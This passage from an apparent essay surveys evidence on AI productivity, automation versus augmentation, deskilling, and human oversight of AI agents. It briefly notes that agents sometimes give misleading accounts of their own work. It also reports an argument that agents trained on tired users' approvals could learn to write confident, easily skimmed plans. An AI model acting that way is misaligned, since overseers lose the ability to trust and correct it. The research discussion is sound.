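| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
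| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues consider the data unreliable and think the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

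One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which left savings of 90% out of the results. Time was also hard to measure when developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Even 12% is modest, but the analysis couldn't include tasks that developers never submitted.

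AI probably makes experienced developers faster, but nobody has measured well by how much. Surveys give much bigger numbers. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in the spring, the median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast, and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR doubts these answers, partly because developers in its 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, and its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

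Newer models seem to help more than slightly older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't measure the speed-up over working without AI, because everyone had an AI model.

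Neither of the developer trials had AI do the tasks by itself, so even a large speed-up would show that AI helps programmers, but not that the two together do better than AI alone. Producing software also takes more than the programmer's time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over to the amount of software finished. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

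### Partnerships that machines outgrew

In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they directed their programs.

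This story was reasonable evidence that a person with a machine beats a machine alone when the best programs and the best players were fairly close in strength, and people still often tell it as proof. Programs have since become far stronger than any person. A player who overrules one today is much more likely to spoil a good move than to fix a bad one, as the condition predicts when *a* approaches 1.

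In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all top games now end in draws. Players still decide which lines the program should examine and for how long, so they may still contribute something. It's hard to say when their contribution stopped mattering much, but Licklider's interim, the period when people and computers do best by working together, seems to have lasted perhaps ten or fifteen years in chess.

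In a more recent case, the advantage of working together may have lasted less than a year. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, program a robot dog to fetch a ball. The team with access to the company's Claude Opus 4.1 model completed more of the tasks, and worked faster, than the team without it. Anthropic had also tried the model alone, and it got stuck on connecting to the robot. The people with Claude therefore did better than either people or Claude alone, although with only one team on each side, some of the difference between the teams could be due to who was on them.

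By June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, with no human help, did all the tasks the teams had completed about 20 times faster than the fastest team. The comparison is between a new model and people who had an old one or none, so it doesn't show whether a person would add anything to Opus 4.7. But ten months after the 2025 result, no one could still use that result to argue that the robot needed a human programmer.

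### One proof, two contributors

Contributions can also shift during a single piece of work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge had two different ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the search towards a setting where they might work for the real one. From then on, Claude supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. One step was deciding how long to make a chain of operations called theta lifts, in an area of mathematics that Alpöge hadn't mastered. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result,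 to 16 November.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. Nobody had to read the whole argument to find mistakes, so a person's ability to repair errors without spoiling correct steps mattered much less than it does for a doctor or a lawyer. Alpöge contributed earlier, by choosing the problem and the direction, and the condition for checking finished answers doesn't cover those choices.

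Claude clearly helped him, since he had expected the problem to take decades. It's harder to say whether there was synergy, because Claude might have found the same route with a less expert guide, or with none, and nobody has run that comparison. The account is also his own, and he works for the company that makes Claude, although he doesn't play down Claude's part.

Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and he plans to work on understanding and simplifying it. By Engelbart's stricter standard, much of the augmentation has yet to happen.

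## Whether AI assistants automate work or augment workers

The best-known evidence on typical AI use comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic studies how people use Claude. Claude is an AI assistant, a general-purpose AI system that answers requests in conversation. Since February 2025, Anthropic has sorted conversations with Claude into "automation" and "augmentation". The two have had fairly similar shares in chat, while businesses that build Claude into their own software mostly use it for automation. But these labels describe how a conversation goes, which is a poor guide to what happens to anyone's job.

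### Five types of conversation

Anthropic uses an AI model to assign each sampled conversation to one of five types. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper on the Anthropic Economic Index, reports that people also checked the classifications. The definitions below come from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), and the sample exchanges are made up.

| Type | What the user does | Sample exchange | Anthropic's label |
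|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | A lawyer asks for a French translation of a contract and takes the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | A programmer asks for a fix, runs it, pastes in the error message and repeats until it works | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | A lawyer drafts a clause with Claude, changing the argument and the wording over several rounds | Augmentation |
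| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | A new associate asks how an indemnity differs from a warranty | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | A lawyer writes a clause and asks Claude to look for loopholes | Augmentation |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart because both take several rounds. In a feedback loop, the user mainly wants the task finished and supplies corrections, while in task iteration the user contributes to the work. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If that person had also suggested a new opening sentence, a classifier could reasonably have labeled the conversation task iteration.

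The totals depend heavily on how feedback loops, an ambiguous category, are classified. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analysed 3,364 task-level patterns from the Index and classed 78.7% as augmentation, which it took as evidence that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work. That figure included feedback loops, which made up 32.5% of the patterns. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation, and under its grouping the same data would be 46.2% augmentation and 53.8% automation.

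### The figures since early 2025

In the first paper, 57% of conversations counted as augmentation and 43% as automation. Anthropic (2026) later gave slightly lower figures for the same data, leaving a few per cent in neither group. The table uses the later figures and covers only Claude.ai, the chat service. The August totals are derived from the changes between August and November that Anthropic reported.

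| Month of data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

By November, more than half of the increase in directive use seen in August had gone. That increase had made it look as if people were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. It also thought the underlying trend was still towards automation, because the November share was higher than January's. That trend is a guess, since it is based on three points, each from a seven-day sample.

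Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation in chat rose slightly again in February 2026, because of small increases in learning and validation. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some of the change between reports may therefore come from who was using Claude in the week sampled.

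Businesses often reach Claude through its programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests without anyone typing into a chat window. In its September report, Anthropic (2025) classified 77% of this business use as automation, compared with about half of chat use. The difference isn't surprising, since no one is working alongside a program that sorts ten thousand customer emails overnight.

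The API figures have become harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that automation in API traffic fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, even though coding work was moving there from chat and becoming more automated as it did. One likely reason is that the coding agent Claude Code, which had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic, splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic's classifier treats as separate tasks, so one large delegated job can appear in the data as dozens of small exchanges. Augmentation in the API rose only slightly, so more of the traffic must have fallen into neither group.

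Anthropic changed the method again in its latest update of the Index, in June 2026. The report uses continuous samples instead of single weeks, and combines chat with Cowork, a newer product in which Claude can work on its own for hours. Its main text gives no new overall split between automation and augmentation, and a new figure wouldn't be directly comparable with the chat series.

### What the labels leave out

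Suppose a shop owner who can't program asks Claude for a program to track stock, and uses whatever Claude writes. That is a directive conversation, so Anthropic counts it as automation. But the owner would never have hired a programmer and can now do something they couldn't do before, which is close to what Engelbart meant by augmentation. The first Index paper made a similar point, that automating simple tasks can enhance what people can do when it is part of a larger project they direct.

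It is just as easy to mistake automation for augmentation. A marketing manager might spend an afternoon working out a campaign with Claude, trading ideas and rejecting most of them. Anthropic would call this task iteration and count it as augmentation. But if the manager used to do this with a junior colleague, Claude has automated part of that colleague's job.

The shares also count every conversation equally. Suppose a worker has nine augmentation conversations that each save five minutes, then delegates ten hours of work to an agent in a tenth. Augmentation makes up 90% of the conversations, but the tenth accounts for about 93% of the time saved. As agents take on longer jobs, a count of conversations becomes a worse measure of how much work people delegate.

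Personal use and coursework, rather than work, made up 54% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. If someone asks why their bread didn't rise, the conversation is classed as learning and counts towards augmentation, but it has no bearing on whether AI helps or replaces workers.

All of this comes from one company's users, who differ from workers in general. In Anthropic's survey for its June report, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Only 12% were women, and the share of their sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower than for men in similar occupations. If half of the respondents had been women and that difference had held, the average automation share would have been almost three points lower. The chat series moved by only four or five points between August and November 2025, so the mix of users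 could matter about as much as the trend.

### The typist and the author

Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on whether you look at a task, a worker, an occupation or the whole economy. For example, an author who used to pay a typist to type up taped chapters might buy dictation software. Like Engelbart's writing machine, the software automates a task and augments the author, who can revise a paragraph while the idea is fresh, but it doesn't augment the typist.

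The effect on typists as an occupation depends on demand. If typing up a chapter took two hours and checking the software's version takes half an hour, each chapter needs a quarter of the labour. Typists would keep the same amount of work only if authors produced four times as many chapters and still paid somebody to check them. To judge the effect on the whole economy, we'd also need to know what readers gain from the extra books and what the typists do next.

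At a public forum in September 2026, Harvard economist Jason Furman asked Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, whether a model that replaced Furman's research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), McCrory said it was both, since it would augment Furman and displace the assistant.

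McCrory also said that Claude had not yet automated all the tasks in any occupation. Although this is true, people can lose their jobs without their whole occupation being automated. If a program takes over a fifth of every analyst's tasks, an employer can get the same work from four analysts instead of five.

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* treats jobs as bundles of tasks. It sorts a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or creates. One shift could easily include all four kinds, so there is no single answer to whether AI automates or augments nursing.

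Smaller units don't completely solve the problem. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses Index data to label each task as automation or augmentation, whichever accounts for more of its conversations. One task counts as augmentation because 48.23% of its conversations were augmentation and 47.87% were automation. Preparing, administering and grading tests counts as automation, by 62% to 36%. But that task combines at least three activities, and a teacher might delegate writing the questions but grade the answers personally.

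The economic model behind Anthropic's scenarios covers the whole American economy in 2030. In scenarios with growth up to about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry. In scenarios with growth faster than any in history, society is far wealthier, but knowledge workers face worse pay and job prospects. AI can therefore augment the economy as a whole and still leave a large group of workers worse off.

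### The economists' dispute

Economists disagree about whether designers should try to avoid automation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI researchers have put too much effort into imitating people. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

Brynjolfsson's main argument is that a machine that imitates workers can substitute for them, which weakens their bargaining power. Workers who are easy to replace can't insist on much of a share of what the business earns. As more people end up in this position, income and political influence move to whoever owns the machines. The workers are then trapped, because people without influence have little chance of changing the arrangement. If a machine instead works only with a person's help, that person keeps some power to demand a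 share.

Suppose a lawyer and a program together earn a firm $1,000 a day. If the program could earn $900 alone, the lawyer adds only $100, and the firm has no reason to pay the lawyer more than that. If the program earns nothing without a lawyer, the firm could afford to pay the lawyer up to $1,000.

Brynjolfsson also argued that augmentation creates more value in the long run. If an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines to do every job that existed then, such as weaving tunics and making pots, the Greeks would have had a great deal of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because automating existing work doesn't produce things nobody can make yet. He didn't oppose all automation, but he thought researchers, managers and governments had excessive incentives for it, including an American tax system that taxes wages more heavily than income from capital.

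Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment many other people. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill and so augmented millions of other drivers, because almost anyone who could drive could now take a passenger across London. Similarly, a program that automates a doctor's diagnosis might let nurses treat patients they would otherwise have to refer. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concluded that it matters more whose tasks a machine automates than whether the machine imitates people.

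Their reply shows that Brynjolfsson's distinction is unreliable as a rule for choosing research projects, but it answers his worry about bargaining power less well. Navigation software still needs a driver, but any driver will do, and a worker whom millions of others could replace also has little bargaining power. In the example of the lawyer and the program, the firm could pay up to $1,000, but if the program lets any graduate do the job, the firm will probably pay whatever a graduate will accept.

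David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer a way to predict which workers gain. In their account, the effect depends on whether a machine removes the expert or the inexpert parts of a job:

- If the machine takes over the inexpert tasks, what remains requires more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls.
- If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains. Pay falls and employment rises.

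They tested this on four decades of changes in American occupations and found both patterns. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. The number of accounting clerks fell and their pay rose, while the number of inventory clerks rose and their pay fell. Asking only whether computers had automated the clerks' work would have missed this difference.

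These results partly support both sides. When automation removes expert tasks, more people enter the occupation, as Agrawal and his co-authors expect, but the people already in it lose pay, which is much of what worries Brynjolfsson. Which effect matters more depends partly on values, because the newcomers may have had worse jobs before. Customers also benefit from cheaper taxis, which these measures of pay and employment don't include.

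Anthropic's January 2026 report contains two examples that fit Autor and Thompson's theory well. If workers no longer did the tasks that people already use Claude for, travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. We'd then expect pay to fall for travel agents and rise for property managers. But this assumes that the tasks disappear from the job, and a travel agent who plans trips with Claude's help still needs to know whether a plan is good.

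### From one to the other and back

The economists mostly compare automation and augmentation at a single point in time. Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski (2021) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* that each tends to lead to the other, so managers can't settle on one for good.

Their argument starts with a task that nobody understands well enough to automate, such as choosing which job applicants to interview. People and a machine work on it together. When the recruiters correct the machine's suggestions, they show which features of an application matter. Eventually the company may understand the task well enough to let the machine do it alone. Later the labour market changes, or the machine starts turning down good applicants, and the company has to bring people back to work out what has gone wrong. Automating one task can also give people time to work with machines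 on the next one.

Raisch and Krakowski thought companies get into trouble by committing too heavily to either automation or augmentation. A company that only automates may lose the expertise it needs when conditions change, while one that insists on involving people in everything gives up gains it could have used elsewhere.

Coding work's shift from chat to the API looks like the first half of this cycle. People worked through programming problems with Claude in conversation, and then more of that kind of work moved into automated workflows. But the Index doesn't track individual companies or tasks, so it can't show that the earlier collaboration made the later automation possible, and better models could have caused both.

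The second half of the cycle is less certain. Some tasks, such as operating lifts, have stayed automated for decades. Raisch and Krakowski's argument works best where the environment keeps changing and mistakes are hard to foresee, which is true of hiring but much less true of lifts.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, examines how employers use these tools. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies include new AI businesses, law firms, truckers, publishers and manufacturers. The researchers chose them for variety, so the proportions below don't apply to companies in general.

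In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that only two of the companies described laying anyone off because of AI, but two-thirds said they were hiring less. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

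Two of Neely's examples show why how people use AI is a poor guide to its effect on jobs. One company introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules, which is clearly automation, and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another company decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. An executive exploring sales figures with Claude is a good example of augmentation, but the analysts' jobs still disappeared.

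Faisal reports that the researchers could categorise about 100 pieces of software that companies had built with AI. Of these, 80% automated tasks that people had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets and drafting meeting notes, and the other 20% replaced existing software. Yet the interviewees said most uses of AI were valuable for increasing output rather than cutting costs. Employees in sales, finance and operations were building tools that once required a developer. Companies were therefore augmenting their existing workers by automating some of their tasks.

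The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to work the models couldn't do, such as sales judgement and strategic decisions, or to code review, which had to keep up with much faster coding. Something similar has happened at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention now limits what agents can produce there, and that the company had been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff while producing more code per person and processing more contracts.

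One reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product and was interviewing its own customers, though the interviews were anonymous. The sample also wouldn't include companies that had tried Claude and given up, or competitors that lost business to the companies using it. And an employer may blame AI for a hiring freeze it would have imposed anyway. Still, the pattern fits other evidence. Neely cites the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow, who told investors in October that efficiency gains meant the company didn't have to hire as many people. He also cites Stanford researchers who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers left open how much of this AI had caused.

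The low number of layoffs also depends on whom you count. Many of the companies had cut back on contractors, especially offshore ones. A company can truthfully say that it hasn't laid off any US employees while a contractor abroad loses most of their income. The people a company never hired are even harder to count, because they don't know which job they would have had.

Anthropic's survey of users has a similar gap. It linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude, and found that those who used it in the most automated ways were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, contrary to the idea that people who delegate the most feel the most threatened. But the survey covered people who use the tool, like the author in the dictation example, and not people whose work it replaces, like the typist. Only 10% of respondents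 thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%.

### Whether a developer can steer AI towards augmentation

McCrory said at the September forum that his team wants to find out whether Anthropic can deliberately develop AI that complements workers instead of displacing them, though he said, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not." Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the idea that people can influence which kinds of technology get invented as well as how quickly.

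Some evidence suggests that developers can influence how people work with a model. Anthropic's June report rated how much autonomy Claude had in each session on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than those in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points, so more capable models can't explain all of it. Product design seems to matter, although people who already want to delegate may choose the product that makes delegating easy.

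However, getting people to collaborate more with Claude is much easier than protecting workers. Anthropic could make Claude ask more questions and offer more explanations, which would raise the share of conversations Anthropic labels as augmentation. The executives in Neely's example might enjoy exploring their data more and still not hire analysts. To influence the effect on jobs, Anthropic would have to predict what thousands of employers will do with the time they save. Many of those employers build products through the API, where they decide how much a person is involved.

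Competition also limits what a developer can do. A customer that wants to automate its document reviews can buy a model from another company if Anthropic's makes that awkward. McCrory acknowledged that decisions like these may involve trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interests, and said he wanted to help the company understand them. He also said that Anthropic shouldn't make such choices for society on its own. Brynjolfsson aims his proposals partly at governments, whose tax rules affect every developer and employer.

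It isn't clear that users want a developer to favour augmentation over automation, either. Anthropic asked survey respondents what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work in collaboration with AI, or for careers and new industries in which people still mattered, and just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people must have given both answers, and they may not agree on which parts are tedious. Checking documents against a list of rules would bore most lawyers, but one of the companies had been planning to hire people to do it.

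## Oversight and skill when people work with AI

Some companies that adopted Claude moved staff from producing work to reviewing it. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring machines, but she was writing about operators of chemical plants and aircraft, so her argument only partly applies to AI.

### What carries over from the control room

Two of her premises carry over almost unchanged to work with AI. People are still responsible for the result, as the associates at Quinn Emanuel are, and they still get less practice at whatever the machine does for them. Her premises about monitoring and taking over have to be applied more carefully.

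AI output is open-ended, which makes it harder to check. A pilot can compare the aircraft's actual speed with the selected one, but someone reviewing an AI-written legal memo has no correct value to compare it with. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that older AI systems produced a single prediction or risk score, while users now have to evaluate long texts and programs for which there is often no single right answer.

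On the other hand, people often have time to check an AI's work, so the out-of-the-loop problem is much milder than in a cockpit. But when an agent deletes files or sends payments, that time only helps if somebody checks before it acts.

AI errors also follow no fixed pattern. Airlines can train pilots for a blocked airspeed sensor because blocked sensors cause similar symptoms each time. A language model may invent a citation in one memo and misread a date in the next, and both memos will be equally fluent. Agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, so a user can't rely on an agent's summary to find its mistakes.

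Finally, the person who uses the AI's work is usually also the one who checks it. An associate who wants to go home therefore has a reason to find the memo acceptable, whereas a plant operator gained little by overlooking a fault.

Frequent errors may keep people alert for now. Bainbridge worried about faults so rare that operators stopped looking for them, whereas the developers whose logs Baumann and colleagues studied objected to an agent's work after almost half of their prompts. Finding mistakes that often gives people both a reason to keep checking and practice at it. If better models make errors rarer, users will become more like Bainbridge's operators.

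### Endoscopists after a period with AI

The closest evidence of deskilling among experienced professionals comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics have AI that helps detect them. Gan and Gan describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and others that compared colonoscopies doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth.

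The study was observational, so something else could have changed between the two periods. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas, for example, or the doctors might have been busier.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to a program pointing things out. A reminder might get them to search carefully again, but it wouldn't restore a lost skill. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from less careful searching by testing the same doctors on the same recordings before they start using AI, after some months with it, and after a few weeks without it.

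### The same model as a chatbot and as a tutor

Unlike doctors, who might lose a skill they already have, students are still learning theirs. In a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, Bastani and others (2025) randomly assigned some to practise mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version of GPT-4 built to tutor, and some without AI. All later took an exam without help. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) gives the results relative to students who practised without AI.

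| Version | Score on practice problems, with AI | Score on the exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | No statistically detectable difference |

Both versions used the same model, but the tutor's instructions made it give hints instead of solutions. When asked to solve 3x + 5 = 20, a plain chatbot can work through the steps and give the answer, x = 5. A tutor might ask what to subtract from both sides and leave the algebra to the student. Designers can therefore set up the same model to replace practice or support it, without new AI research.

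The result is weaker evidence that tutoring works. The tutored students did far better on the practice problems, but the trial detected no benefit on the exam and could have missed a small disadvantage. Fan concludes only that the comparison suggests design can reduce the harm. The comparison shows more clearly that a student's score with AI is a poor guide to what the student has learned.

### Programmers learning a new library

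In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning something for work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

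The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27 (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference was not significant. Everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The paper doesn't show that AI made anyone slower, and a lower score on one new library is weak evidence about general ability. Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were nonetheless treating the paper as proof that AI makes you slower and dumber.

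Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
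| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

By Anthropic's labels, some of these people were automating and others augmenting, in the same half hour with the same assistant. But the groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn.

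The experiment has other limits. Participants were told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. According to Anthropic, the quiz covered concepts they had used only a few minutes earlier, so it can't show what they would remember in a month. Shen and Tamkin didn't test whether coding agents do more harm than a chat assistant, but they give a plausible reason to expect it: users of an agent don't have to think through as many questions.

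### Later and contrary results

Some later experiments found similar harm. Fan's review describes trials by Liu and others, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI improved people's immediate performance but left them performing about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In Barcaui's study of 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

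Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised trial with 211 people, where those given access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Kumar and others had 968 people practise empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them, and most of the study's measures improved by almost one standard deviation.

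These results are consistent with the idea that people learn from the parts of the work they do themselves. But Fan points out that the experiments randomised access to AI or the tool's design, not how much of the thinking people did. More effort also isn't always better. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and others, students given only prompts to reflect on their work often didn't act on them, and those given both prompts and direct advice revised the most.

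Most studies of what people do when left to themselves are prone to selection bias. For example, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Some of those who asked may have done so because they found the puzzles harder.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. These contests may admit mainly people who use AI to learn, because contestants have to compete without it.

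Learners seem to gain more from tools designed for learning than from general assistants. Those using one such environment, *AI Cosmos* (2026), gained 0.56 standard deviations more than learners with a plain assistant. The 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 1.05, so the advantage could be small, and the researchers measured it immediately after the session.

None of this shows whether AI is reducing skill across the population. Fan notes that the experiments have at most about a thousand participants each, while the companies with data on millions of conversations don't see what users can do afterwards without AI. A high share of augmentation in the Anthropic Economic Index therefore doesn't show that users are becoming more capable.

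### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI agents makes people less able to oversee them, or, as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent, a person needs attention, critical judgement, and knowledge of the work and of what the agent is currently doing. Agents take more steps than people can follow, and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People also get less practice at the work because the agent does it. They therefore become worse at catching mistakes while agents take on more consequential actions.

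They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI partly on whether users approve of what it does. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more such plans, which the next user would check even less carefully.

The position paper has no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites supports parts of its argument better than the whole. Studies show that people accept wrong suggestions from AI, and that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Developers also report feeling distant from the code they have to review. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that they had lost any ability.

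Much of this evidence comes from studies of chatbots and decision aids, or from people's own reports. The claim that months of overseeing agents make people worse at it is an inference. To test it directly, researchers would have to measure how many errors the same people catch before and after those months. The feedback loop is even more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

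Their phrase also covers two very different kinds of oversight. Someone who approves everything without reading it gets no practice, while someone who checks carefully and later finds out what they missed might improve.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user a page to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The difference between a page and an action is important, but fast progress could also help users if newer agents make fewer mistakes.

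Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who say that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but people rarely read explanations closely, and the explanations can be wrong. A better interface also doesn't help someone who needs a break after six hours of approving requests.

The most ambitious objection is that AI will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that regulations require oversight now. They also doubt that training on people's preferences will produce such alignment, since people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers. These are good arguments against dropping oversight altogether, but weaker ones against handing particular checks to machines, as Anthropic did with its coding agent's commands.

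### What programmers check and what they miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's scrutiny of an agent changes as they use it repeatedly. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who defended agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman. In the study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three.

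In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done.

One of the silent defects was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, but entering a $20 charge and a $20 refund would, because the program would show a balance of $20 instead of zero. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

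| What participants did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked more than the study required | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
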